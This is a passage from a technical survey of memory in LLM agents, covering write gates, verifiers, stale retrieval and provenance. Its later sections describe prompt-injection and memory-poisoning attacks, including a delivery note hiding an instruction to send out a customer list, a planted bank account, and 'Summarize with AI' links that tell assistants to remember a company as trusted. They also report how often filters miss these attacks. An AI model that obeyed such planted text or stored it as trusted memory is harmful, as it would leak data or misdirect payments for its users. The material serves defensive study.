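Other gates can also miss errors. In *Learning What to Retain* (2026), the write score rises with a record's relevance to the task and falls with its similarity to existing records. Zhang and Li (2026) explain in *ConsistencyGate* that such scores miss errors because a wrong record can be just as relevant, new and recent as the correct one. For example, a record might say that Alice graduated in 2015 when she graduated in 2012.

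### Checking a record against its source

Zhang and Li's own gate has a language model rate five times, from 0 to 1, how strongly the source supports a proposed record, and admits the record if the average is at least 0.7. They tested it on pairs of records, one true and one false, that differed in one detail, such as the country somebody had moved from. Without a gate, both records in each pair were admitted, so half of the admitted records were false.

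| Test | False share of admitted records | True records admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Short artificial texts | 1.2% | 100% |
| Long conversations | 34.1% | 58% |
| Conversations about personal details | 36.7% | 93% |

In the long conversations, the gate admitted 29 of the 50 true records and 15 of the 50 false ones. It rejected many true records because the supporting evidence was implicit or spread over many turns. In the conversations about personal details, it admitted 38 of 41 true records and 22 of 41 false ones. In both tests, the store already contained the true facts, so the gate could compare the false records with them. A fact about a new subject would be harder to check.

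These figures are for Qwen2.5-32B. Llama-3.3-70B did better on the long conversations. It admitted 68% of the true records, and 19.0% of all the records it admitted were false.

Liu and Zhao found a similar problem with records that memory systems had written. Across three models and several ways of checking, the verifiers admitted between 59% and about 90% of the unsupported records. Showing them more of the conversation helped them recognise valid records, but made two of the three models admit more unsupported ones. With more text to search, a model can find something that seems to support each part of a record and miss that nothing supports the parts combined.

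More detailed checks can also reject supported records. Liu and Zhao asked the verifiers to confirm four additional details, all true, about such records. The share of records admitted fell from 93.3% to 2.6% with Gemma and from 97.4% to 35.5% with Llama, but hardly changed with Qwen. Adding questions to a checklist may therefore cause an agent to store almost nothing in long-term memory.

Checks like these test whether a record is supported by its source, not whether it is true, so "52 oak chairs" would pass. The result of a check may still be useful later, and *MemGuard* (2026) stores the verifier's verdict with each record.

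### Repetition is not evidence

When several agents share a store, their agreement on a claim is weak evidence for it if they all got it from the same source. Suppose a shared folder at the warehouse contains a note that the Leeds depot accepts deliveries until 6 pm. The depot now closes at 4 pm, but nobody has changed the note. Five agents read it while planning deliveries, and each proposes the 6 pm closing time as a memory. A system that counts mentions would count five reports of the 6 pm closing time, although all of them rely on one note.

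The argument against counting these as five pieces of evidence has three steps:

1. A report supports a claim only if the report is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false.
2. An agent that simply copies a note repeats the claim whether it is true or false.
3. The copies therefore add no support beyond that of the note.

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a source reports it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. One report makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour, a probability of 80%. Five independent reports make the odds 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. With one note and five copies of it, the probability is still 80%.

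Repetition may still be some evidence that a note is true, because agents may not copy blindly. If each agent would reject a false note 20% of the time and never reject a true one, each repetition multiplies the odds that the note is true by 1/0.8 = 1.25. Five repetitions bring those odds to about 12 to 1, or 92%. Five independent reports would raise them much more. If the agents have no way to judge the claim, as with a depot's closing time, repetition adds no evidence.

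Different sources may not be independent either. Agents that use the same model, prompt or tool can make the same mistake separately, and even different models often choose the same wrong answer. An older memory may also come from the same conversation as the new record, so Liu and Zhao did not accept earlier memories as independent evidence when they checked a record.

### Promote, reject or review

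Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, built a gate called GovMem around this argument. It handles each candidate in four steps:

1. It groups similar observations and keeps the details of where each came from, such as its source, prompt and the event that led to it.
2. It estimates how much independent support the claim has, without counting observations that share a source, prompt or tool as separate votes.
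3. It looks for evidence against the claim and checks where the claim applies, such as a particular project or software version.
4. It promotes the candidate to long-term memory, rejects it or sends it to a person for review.

The main measure is the false promotion rate, the share of promoted records that the system should not have written. On artificial examples designed to include copied and outdated claims, counting mentions gave a rate of 59.7% and GovMem gave 4.0%.

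The researchers then used records of real agent work from their own project. People reviewed 120 candidate memories and labelled 67 as safe to write and the rest as unsafe or in need of review.

| Rule | Promoted | Sent to review | False promotion | Safe records promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count mentions | 120 | 0 | 44.2% | 100% |
| Check sources and scope | 105 | 5 | 37.1% | 98.5% |
| Ask GPT-5.5 | 72 | 45 | 9.7% | 97.0% |
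| Review everything that is not independent | 61 | 59 | 3.3% | 88.1% |
| GovMem | 31 | 83 | 3.2% | 44.8% |

(The two counts for the fourth rule follow from its reported rates.)

GovMem reduced false promotion from 37.1% to 3.2% (one wrong record among 31), but it sent 69% of the candidates to a person. On the 35 candidates held out for testing, its rate was 11.1% (95% interval: 0% to 37.5%), compared with 40.0% for the rule that checks only sources and scope.

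The fourth rule is much simpler: it has a person review every candidate that lacks independent support and applies the source and scope check to the rest. It was about as safe as GovMem, promoted 59 safe records compared with GovMem's 30, and needed fewer reviews. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that GovMem does not outperform it. However, GovMem produces a more detailed account of each decision, which may help a developer who later wants to automate some of the reviews.

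In a subset of 83 candidates, 15% of the 46 with independent support were unfit to promote, compared with 84% of the 37 whose support was copied, shared, untrustworthy or of unknown origin. This difference is partly built into the labels, because the instructions allowed a "safe" label only if the support was independent or somebody had explicitly verified the claim. Promoting a true claim backed only by five copied reports would still count as a false promotion. The false-promotion rate therefore measures how often a system writes records without good enough evidence, rather than how often it writes false ones.

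Applying either rule also requires knowing where each observation came from. A harness that stores only summaries has usually lost this information by the time the agent proposes a memory.

### When no candidate was safe

Qi and colleagues also tested candidates from the records of two coding agents outside their project, SWE-agent and OpenHands. They selected 133 difficult or influential cases, of which 11 had passed an automatic check for signs of verification, 72 had been promoted under an earlier version of the independence rule, and 50 were borderline. Two people reviewed each case and then settled their disagreements.

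None of the 133 proposed memories was judged safe to write automatically. Of these, 114 were rejected, including all 11 that the automatic check had approved, and 19 were marked as needing further review. Much of the apparent verification was standard output from testing software, such as warnings and status lines, which did not show that the proposed memory was true. Other proposed memories were lists of files, accounts of failed edits or notes that applied only to one bug.

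The result shows that a gate can work well on its developers' own data and fail on another agent's records. It doesn't mean that coding agents never produce anything worth remembering, because the sample was chosen for its difficulty.

Before discussion, the reviewers gave the same label in 58.6% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.208. Most disagreements were about whether to reject a candidate or review it further, and the two reviewers never agreed that a candidate was safe. The finding that none was safe is therefore better supported than the division into 114 and 19. The low agreement also means that when a gate relies on human review, what enters the store will depend partly on who the reviewers are.

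## Bringing stored records back into the context

When the harness retrieves a record from long-term memory, it admits that record a second time, often months after the first. Even a careful check when the record was written could cover only what was known then. Most systems choose which records to retrieve by their similarity to the current task.

### What similarity measures

A typical system turns the task and each record into embeddings, *q* and *m*, and ranks the records by cosine similarity:

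sim(*q*, *m*) = (*q* · *m*) / (|*q*| × |*m*|)

Some systems rank records by the cosine similarity between each record's embedding and the task's, which is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and lower when they diverge. Other systems rank records by the words they share with the task. Neither method accounts for whether a record is true, when the agent wrote it or where it applies.

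Suppose the warehouse agent stored "We have 52 oak chairs in stock" in March and "We have 22 oak chairs in stock" in April. If a manager asks how many oak chairs there are, both records match the question almost equally well, so their ranking is close to arbitrary. A record about oak chairs in the Leeds showroom would also score highly, even though it describes another building.

### True when written, false now

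*STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) describes a harder case. A user tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day. Months later, the user mentions breaking a leg at basketball and asks for a commuting plan for the week. The cycling record was true when it was stored, so a gate would have been right to admit it, and nothing the user said later directly contradicts it. The old record also ranks higher by similarity, because a question about commuting resembles cycling to work far more than it resembles a basketball injury.

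The benchmark contains 400 such scenarios, in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens, with three questions about each. For the cyclist, the first asks whether the user still cycles to work. The second asks for a bicycle maintenance plan on the false assumption that the user rides daily, and the third asks for a commuting plan. The best model answered 55.2% of all questions correctly. *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation, identifies it as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model had the conversation in its context, so a failure to retrieve the newer evidence cannot explain its errors.

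Some of the scenarios have debatable answers. In one, a user who lives in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot after dry heat drove it indoors, and the model should infer that the user has moved. The user could be on holiday, so a model that kept the Portland record would be wrong by the benchmark's standard but not obviously unreasonable.

Deleting the old record is not always right either, because it may be true again once the cyclist's leg heals. If a store can only keep or delete records, both options are poor here, but a store that records when a fact applies could suspend it.

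### When the old and new records arrive together

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models use a correction that the system has retrieved. It uses a benchmark of numbered statements in which a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one on the same subject. For example, an early statement might name Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one might name Thomas Kyd. The prompt explains the rule, so the correct answer is Kyd.

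For each of 74 questions, the researchers built two sets of four statements. The first set contained the current statement and three unrelated ones, and the second replaced one of the unrelated statements with the outdated statement. With the outdated statement included, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6%, and Qwen3-14B's from 100% to 87.8%. In all 50 cases where a right answer became wrong, the model gave the outdated value.

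Raising the budget for retrieved statements from 64 to 512 tokens lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy on the full set of 100 questions from 45% to 32%, although the current statement was present every time.

The outdated values often matched what the models had learned in training (Beaumarchais did write the play), while the updates were invented. The experiment therefore mixes the effect of an old record with that of prior knowledge, as Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge. A model might do better when a stock count changes from 52 to 22, since it would not have learned either number in training. Both models were also small, and Qwen3 ran with its reasoning turned off.

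The practical remedy is to prevent the agent from using an outdated record in place of its replacement. AAIF recommends storing each record's source, scope, writer, time of observation and verification status, and whether something has superseded it. Ranking newer records higher is not enough, because a recent guess should not outrank an older decision that somebody approved. These labels help only if some part of the system recognises that one record supersedes another. This is easy when a new stock count replaces an old one, but harder when a record of a broken leg implies that an earlier record, such as one describing a running routine, is out of date.

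### Repeating a retrieved experience

Agents also store past tasks with the actions they took, and retrieve these as examples to follow. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three such agents. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about patient records, AgentDriver predicts a path for a car, and the CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks on networks of connected devices. They ran mostly on GPT-4o-mini. Each attempted between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks and retrieved one to four past tasks for each one.

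Xiong and colleagues found that the more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern they call experience-following. This correlation alone does not prove that agents copy the stored output, since similar tasks tend to have similar correct answers.

Better evidence comes from a second test, in which the researchers had AgentDriver retrieve the same past tasks but replaced its own stored outputs with correct ones. Performance differed from the start, so the content of the records mattered. When the agent stored everything, the gap between the two versions widened during the run. An error in a retrieved record led to a similar error in the new task, and the agent then stored the faulty output as another example.

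The researchers also compared four rules for what to store:

| What the agent added to memory | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its starting records | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that passed a comparison with the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

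Storing every task was worse than storing nothing new, though the difference was negligible for the CIC-IoT Agent. The last rule simulates a careful human reviewer. A working agent has no correct answers to check its work against, so the third row is closer to what a developer can expect without human review. For AgentDriver, the result in that row is still lower than in the first.

### Stored failures and lucky successes

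An agent that follows a stored experience of failure tends to fail in the same way. A lucky success is harder to catch, because its result would pass even a comparison with the correct answer. *MemGuard* describes a web agent that filters a table and edits the first row, which happens to be the correct one. If the agent stores these steps as a method, it will edit the wrong row when a later table has a different order.

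One way to find such records is to track the results when the agent uses them. Xiong and colleagues deleted any record that the agent had retrieved more than a set number of times with poor average results. When they scored results against the answer key, this raised EHRAgent's accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% and the CIC-IoT Agent's from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model scored the results, the CIC-IoT Agent's accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, apparently because the scores led to useful records being deleted. The method also needs several bad results before it deletes a record, so it can't prevent harm from the first one, such as a large mistaken payment.

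### Keeping the verifier's judgement

MemGuard tries to recognise lucky successes before they become active memories, and keeps its judgement of each record for use at retrieval. After every task, a verifier model reads the log and scores it from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

- task completion, meaning that visible evidence shows the task is done;
- evidence consistency, meaning that the log supports the final output;
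- execution validity, meaning that the commands or clicks were valid;
- generalisability, meaning that the lesson should apply beyond this task.

The system uses the probability that the verifier assigns to each score, where the model's provider makes these available. It rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and takes the expected value:

score for one criterion = Σ *p*(*v*) × (*v* − 1)/4

If the verifier gives a probability of 0.2 to a 3, 0.5 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5, the result is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.775. The reward is the average of these results over the four criteria. In the paper's example of the edited table row, the verifier gives 3, 3, 3 and 2, so the reward is about 0.44 if each of those scores has a probability of 1.

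The system calculates an uncertainty score from how close the reward is to the borderline and how much the criteria disagree. Neither signal alone can push the score past its threshold. If the two together do, the verifier rereads the log with instructions to concentrate on the evidence, and then on the risks. A separate confidence value reflects how well the labels, scores and explanations agree. A record becomes active only if its reward is at least 0.70 and its confidence at least 0.60. Otherwise the system rejects it, holds it as provisional or turns it into a warning. The lucky edit, for example, becomes an instruction to check a row's identity before changing it.

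At retrieval, a filter first removes records with unsafe labels or low confidence. The system then ranks the rest with a weighted sum:

0.40 × relevance + 0.25 × quality + 0.15 × successful reuse + 0.10 × applicability + 0.10 × recency − 0.30 × verifier risk − 0.20 × conflict − 0.15 × staleness

Each factor lies between 0 and 1. The maximum verifier risk lowers a record's score as much as a 0.75 drop in relevance would, so a record that closely matches the task can still rank below a safer one.

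The researchers ran four models on four benchmarks of command-line, software and web tasks. MemGuard had the highest average success in all 16 combinations. Its largest gain over ReasoningBank, the best earlier system in the comparison, was 7.9 percentage points on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. The researchers also tested a one-time filter, which uses the verifier to accept or reject records and then discards the verifier's judgement.

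| WebArena success | No memory | ReasoningBank | One-time filter | MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-Flash | 32.8% | 38.6% | 42.6% | 44.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus | 44.2% | 50.5% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 39.4% | 45.4% | 49.6% | 50.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 56.4% | 63.1% | 67.8% | 69.1% |

On this benchmark, the one-time filter supplies most of the improvement for every model except Qwen-3.5-Plus, which has the largest gain and benefits more from keeping the judgement. *MemGuard* attributes most of the improvement to keeping the judgement. Averaged over all 16 combinations, MemGuard gains about 4.2 points over ReasoningBank, of which the filter accounts for 1.6.

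The remaining gain has several possible causes, because the full system also merges duplicates, resolves conflicts and archives old records. To test retrieval separately, the researchers ranked records by meaning alone and left the other parts in place. Qwen-3.5-Plus's success rate on WebArena fell from 58.4% to 50.1%, slightly below ReasoningBank's, so reusing the labels seems to matter, at least for that model.

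### What the verifier cannot see

The verifier reads only what the agent observed, such as error messages, public test results and confirmations on a web page. This keeps the benchmark's answers out of memory, but it also means a false tool output can mislead the verifier in the same way as the agent.

Suppose the warehouse agent runs the stock tool, reads the outdated count of 52 and confirms an order for 40 chairs. It then proposes a lesson: "To confirm an order, run the stock tool once and reply." According to the log, the task was completed, the answer matched the evidence and the tool call had no errors. The lesson would also apply to other orders, so it could pass all four criteria. The agent would then repeat the mistake, relying on a record marked as verified.

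The researchers measured the verifier's errors in two ways. They compared nearly 52,000 of its judgements on task completion with the benchmarks' official results, and found that it had accepted 9.3% of failed tasks as complete. They also inspected 800 decisions by hand and found 60 in which the verifier had wrongly accepted an experience:

| What happened to the 60 | Number |
|---|---|
| Blocked by later checks | 38 |
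| Became active | 22 |
| Later retrieved | 18 |
| Influenced an action | 12 |
| Linked to a failed task | 6 |

The later checks clearly help, but most of the records that got past them went on to influence the agent.

Another test changed 30% of the verifier's labels at random. Qwen-3.5-Plus's success on WebArena fell from 58.4% to 52.1% with MemGuard and from 52.0% to 43.5% with the one-time filter. Random errors are easier to contain than errors from a faulty tool, because they can leave similar records with conflicting labels, which the system can notice. A stock tool that is always a day behind produces records that agree with each other. Switching to a verifier from another company lowered success only slightly, but the new verifier would still read the same log. None of these tests gave the agent false tool outputs, so they don't measure that danger directly.

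### Links to the original evidence

A stored summary is easier to check if the system keeps the text it was made from. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TierMem, a system with two layers. The lower layer holds the full conversation log, unchanged, in pages of about 1,000 tokens. The upper layer holds short summaries, each linked to the pages it came from.

In one example, a user mentions a severe peanut allergy, but the summary keeps only "dietary preferences". When the user later asks whether a snack is safe, the summary lacks the detail needed to answer. A small model called the router reads the question and the retrieved summaries and checks whether they contain enough to answer. If not, the system opens the linked pages and, if necessary, searches the rest of the log.

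On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, the results were:

| What the system read | Correct | Input tokens per question | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | 260 | 1.2 s |
| Summaries, and the log when the router called for it | 85.1% | 3,980 | 6.8 s |
| The log every time | 87.3% | 7,398 | 17.2 s |

Zhu and colleagues report a 54.1% reduction in input tokens compared with always reading the log, but this figure excludes the 584 tokens per question that the router itself reads. With those included, as in the table, the reduction is about 46%.

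The links made answers traceable and also improved accuracy. Without them, the system had to search the whole log whenever the summaries didn't contain enough information, and its accuracy on those questions was 77.5% instead of 81.7%.

The router recognised 71.7% of the questions that needed the log, and the system answered the rest from inadequate summaries. The router also checks for missing detail, not errors. "Dietary preferences" is visibly vague, but a summary that changed a peanut allergy to a walnut allergy would look complete, and nothing would prompt the system to open the log.

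Outdated summaries pose the same problem. LongMemEval, another test of long conversations, includes questions about facts that changed. The system with the router answered 74.4% of these correctly, no better than summaries alone (75.6%) and well below the full log (84.6%). To guard against distorted or outdated summaries, a developer could require the agent to open the log before any high-stakes action, even when the summary seems sufficient. The log would still contain only what the agent was told, which may be wrong.

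### Learning when to retrieve

Most systems retrieve a fixed number of records at fixed moments, even when the store holds nothing useful. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes MEMCON, a system that sits between the agent and an existing store and learns when retrieval helps. At each decision, it checks a few facts about the situation, such as the type of goal, the size of the store and whether the agent has just repeated an action. It then chooses among options that include a shallow or deep search, a reworded search, a plan from an earlier success, and no retrieval.

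The choice comes from a table of values, *Q*(*s*, *a*), for each situation *s* and option *a*. MEMCON picks the option with the highest

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* × √(ln *N*(*s*) / *N*(*s*, *a*))

where *N*(*s*) counts the decisions made in that situation, *N*(*s*, *a*) counts how often MEMCON chose that option there, and *c* sets how much it explores. The second term favours options it has rarely tried. After the task, it moves each value it used towards the reward, which is positive for success and usually negative for failure, with less weight on earlier decisions. Looking up the table requires no call to a language model.

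With GPT-4.1-mini, using MEMCON to control the memory store G-Memory raised average success across six benchmarks by 2.6 to 4.2 percentage points over G-Memory alone, and used 10.9% to 24.1% fewer input tokens, depending on the agent framework. In one of the three frameworks, G-Memory alone lowered the score on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, from 69.5% without memory to 66.5%, so indiscriminate retrieval can evidently do harm. Adding MEMCON raised the score to 71.5%. However, several of the signals MEMCON relies on stayed constant in the question-answering tests, so the gains on those tests are weak evidence that it adapts to the situation.

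MEMCON learns from task success rather than the accuracy of its records. Its table can show that retrieval tends to help with a type of task, but it has no entry for the age or source of an individual record. MEMCON also turns the steps of a successful task into a general plan by replacing specific objects with categories. If the task succeeded by luck, MEMCON would get a bad plan and a reward for having used it.

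### Warnings on notes from other agents

When several agents share a store, the harness can add a warning to each record it returns. *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*, Argha's abstract for a conference talk, describes a controlled test of such warnings at Arcade.dev, which makes tools for agents. Before stored text, the server placed a warning that another agent had written it and that it might be out of date. These warnings cut one class of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%.

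This effect is far larger than that of the reliability labels on search results in the overreliance study. But the two results are hard to compare because the abstract does not name the models, give the number of trials or define contamination. It also gives no figure for how often the warning led agents to ignore correct notes.

An AAIF post calls the result "a large improvement and a terrible security boundary". Some arithmetic supports the criticism of its security. If each bad note independently has a 33.3% chance of misleading the agent, an agent that reads three bad notes will follow at least one about 70% of the time (1 − 0.667³).

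Argha combines the warnings with measures that depend less on the model's reaction. Each record has a footer with its writer and date, and the system assigns a risk level to operations that write to the store. A record about a file also includes a code identifying the file's version when the record was written. Ordinary software can compare this code with the current version and detect a change before the model reads the record. A mismatch gives the harness a definite reason to have the agent read the file again, although the record may still be correct if the edit was to another part of the file. Records about people or stock have no such code, so the agent has to ask the person or run the tool again.

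## Planted inputs and limits on what they can cause

Most of the errors described so far were accidents. An attacker can also plant a false or harmful input where an agent will read it. The input enters the context and long-term memory by the same routes as any other text, but the attacker can word it to pass the checks and match the agent's later tasks.

### Errors, injected instructions and poisoned memories

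Three invented cases at the warehouse show the differences:

- **Accidental error.** The stock tool returns an old count. Nobody intended to mislead the agent.
- **Prompt injection.** A supplier's delivery note contains a hidden instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. The attack works if the agent obeys text that it should only read.
- **Memory poisoning.** An email mentions a supplier's new bank account, which is false. The agent stores the number and, three weeks later, pays an invoice into that account.

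Prompt injection and memory poisoning overlap, because an injected instruction can cause an agent to store something, but they differ in how long they last. Dash and colleagues point out that an injection has to be in the context each time it takes effect, whereas memory poisoning needs only one successful write. They also distinguish attacks with a detectable pattern, such as an explicit command, from attacks that look like ordinary content.

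### Why a filter misses a planted fact

An injection filter looks for signs that a text contains instructions aimed at the model. Suppose two emails about a supplier's new bank account differ only in the last two digits of the account number, and only one number is correct. A filter that reads only the text cannot tell which one. If it rejects both emails, it also blocks every genuine change of account. Telling them apart requires information from another source, such as a phone call to the supplier.

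*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) evaluates Aegis, a memory system made by Karunanidhi's own company. Aegis screens every write to memory in up to four stages. It detected 83.2% of injected instructions in one standard test, and flagged 1.5% of harmless texts that contained suspicious words.

Karunanidhi then took 120 questions about long chat histories and had a model write three short exchanges stating a wrong answer to each. These 360 false records made up about 1.2% of the store. The filter admitted all of them, and the agent's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. A false record ranked first in the search results for every question. The test assumes an attacker who knows what users will ask, but nobody refined the false statements to make them more effective.

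Dash and colleagues ran four injection filters on memory attacks:

| Filter | Attacks with a pattern detected | Ordinary-looking attacks detected | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| CommandSans | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PromptArmor | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |

DataFilter flagged harmless texts more often than attacks. PromptArmor, which uses a large language model, did much better, catching over 40% of the ordinary-looking attacks. Some of these attacks are probably suspicious even without a command. One example in the paper presents an outside login page as normal company procedure, whereas Karunanidhi's false records concerned details such as how many playlists a user has. Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks raised its detection of ordinary-looking ones to 46.7%, but it then flagged 5.3% of harmless texts.

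### Agents that remember more are easier to poison

MPBench, a benchmark by Dash and colleagues, contains 3,240 attacks. In each test, an agent performs a task that involves planted text. The researchers then inspect the agent's memory and give it a related request in a new session. They tested two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on the model GPT-OSS-120B.

On average, 50.46% of attacks got the harmful content into memory. The paper's other headline figure, 41.05%, covers only those successful writes and gives the share that changed the agent's behaviour in the later session. It is therefore not the share of all attacks that did harm. Both figures are averages of two very different agents:

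| | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks written to memory | 34.25% | 66.67% |
| Successful writes that changed later behaviour | 17.40% | 64.70% |
| All attacks that changed later behaviour | about 5% | about 43% |
| Planted facts written to memory | 8.33% | 64.50% |

(The third row comes from multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results.)

Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to how readily each agent uses its memory. Hermes has a broader policy on what to store, and it compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw retrieves records only when the model calls a search tool. The explanation is plausible, but comparing two agents that differ in several ways can't show how much each difference contributes. In some tests, the researchers put the planted text directly in the prompt instead of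 having a tool return it.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compares five memory systems over longer periods. Its benchmark has 155 trajectories, which are sequences of 3 to 60 tasks in office work, travel, banking and messaging. In each, one tool output contains a harmful instruction, usually in the first task, and there are no later attacks. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna on the 93 trajectories that stay within one of these subjects.

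| Memory system | Instruction stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent acted on it | Trajectories with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |

All five systems were susceptible. Four of them stored the instruction almost every time, so most of the difference between those four arose after storage. Graphiti, for example, keeps the full text of a session but returns short facts drawn from it, and these often left out the instruction. When the researchers used a model to reword the instruction for each memory system, the share of affected trajectories rose to between 30.1% and 71.0%.

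Agents that acted on the instruction also sometimes copied it into new records of what they had done. In about 40% of the A-MEM tasks where the agent retrieved the instruction, at least one copy came from one of these later records. Deleting the original record would not have removed those copies.

A store full of ordinary conversations gave some protection, because the planted record had to compete with more records. With about 50 earlier conversations in memory, agents acted on the instruction in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and with Letta they never did. A-MEM and Memora had the highest rates in this test and also answered questions about the earlier conversations most accurately. This fits the pattern in MPBench, but five systems are too few to establish a general trade-off between useful and safe memory.

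### Attempts in deployed products

Companies have already tried to plant records in assistants' memories. Microsoft (2026) reviewed 60 days of links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts that attempted this, from 31 companies in fields including health and finance. The links were behind buttons such as "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

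These were ordinary businesses that wanted to be recommended, and free software made the buttons easy to add. Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they succeeded, and it reports that their effect varied between assistants and over time. The method is hard to stop with defences based on source labels, because the instruction arrives as the user's own message.

OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a vulnerability that Cisco researchers found in the coding agent Claude Code and named MemoryTrap. It meant that a routine developer workflow could lead to a persistent prompt injection. OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, lists memory and context poisoning among the ten main risks for agents.

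### Information without authority

Because filters miss so much, several researchers propose a different rule: unverified text may inform an answer, but it may not authorize an action. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. Software cannot reliably tell a planted fact from a true one by reading it.
2. It can record where a value came from and refuse to act on one from an untrusted source.
3. Actions such as payments are costly to undo, while a user can still question an answer.
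4. The strictest check therefore belongs immediately before an action.

An agent under this rule can still read and summarise any email. It cannot pay an account because an email mentioned it.

When an agent rewrites information, the record of where it came from has to be kept. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning (2026)* describes how an agent can restate a web page in its own words. The note then looks like the agent's own memory, and its untrusted origin is lost. A digital signature does not solve this, because an attacker may have hijacked a component authorized to write records, as *Proof-of-Execution Memory (2026)* explains.

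Enforcing the rule has a cost even when nobody attacks. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, measured both protection and cost with six models in a simulated back office. Over 60 sessions, an agent handled requests such as paying invoices, and read documents that contained true details, false details and harmful instructions. Each model received 150 planted items under each of three conditions:

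- With no defence, stored records carried no source.
- With labels, the model could read whether each record came from the user or from an outside document.
- With enforcement, the harness also refused to act on an outside record until the user confirmed it.

| Model | No defence | Labels | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
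| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The figures give the share of planted items that later caused a wrong action. Labels worked far better here than on search results in the overreliance study, possibly because these agents could ask the user instead of having to choose an answer. Llama almost never asked, so it needed the enforcement. The remaining 5% occurred because the simulated user approved one false detail in ten. When that user approved half, the figure for Llama rose to 15%.

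Without any planted items, enforcement lowered the share of requests that agents completed correctly without involving the user from between 89% and 100% to 86% for all six models. The figure is the same for every model because the test contains 15 true details from outside documents, and each requires one exchange with the user when an action first depends on it. After that exchange, the harness treats the detail as the user's own statement. The test has 105 requests with a known answer, so 15/105 = 14% need an exchange.

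The cautious models completed fewer requests without asking the user under labels alone than under enforcement. With labels alone, Gemini completed only 70% without asking. The memory system had merged the user's answers with outside records and marked the result as untrusted, so the agent asked the same question again. Under enforcement, the harness kept the user's answers separate from outside records.

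The planted texts were simple. The simulated user always knew the right answer, but a real user might check a false account number against the same email it came from. Motwani also assumes that attackers cannot write in the user's messages, but the "Summarize with AI" links let them do so.

### Context-to-Execution Integrity, step by step

Motwani's rules treat a stored value as either trusted or untrusted. A tool call usually has several parts, and an outside document may be a reasonable source for some of them but not for others. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes CXI, a system that checks each part separately. CXI builds on research into information flow, which goes back at least to Dorothy Denning's 1976 model. CaMeL, a 2025 system, had already applied that research to language models.

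Suppose that an agent reads an invoice in an email and proposes a payment. In this invented case, CXI would work as follows:

1. **Protect the fields that matter.** Before the agent runs, a developer writes a policy that classifies every field of the payment tool. The recipient's account, the order number and the approval status are protected fields, because they determine what the payment does or whether it may happen. The harness refuses a call that contains an unclassified field.
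2. **Let narrow, validated values through.** The order number may come from the email if ordinary code confirms that it matches an open order. This permission covers only the order number field, so the email still cannot supply the account.
3. **Keep other text as data.** The agent can quote the email in a note to the accounts department. If another agent reads that note later, the quoted text counts as untrusted again.
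4. **Authorize the exact effect.** This step applies to content that a tool will carry out, such as a database command or a change to a program. A validator approves the specific change, and any later edit cancels the approval.
5. **Authorize the call itself.** The harness issues a permission that works once, for this payment. An email that asks the agent to "try again" cannot cause a second payment.
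6. **Admit or refuse.** A fixed rule compares all of these permissions with the proposed action.

The rule in the last step is

Admit(*m*) ⇒ Fields(*m*) ∧ Effects(*m*) ∧ Invoke(*m*)

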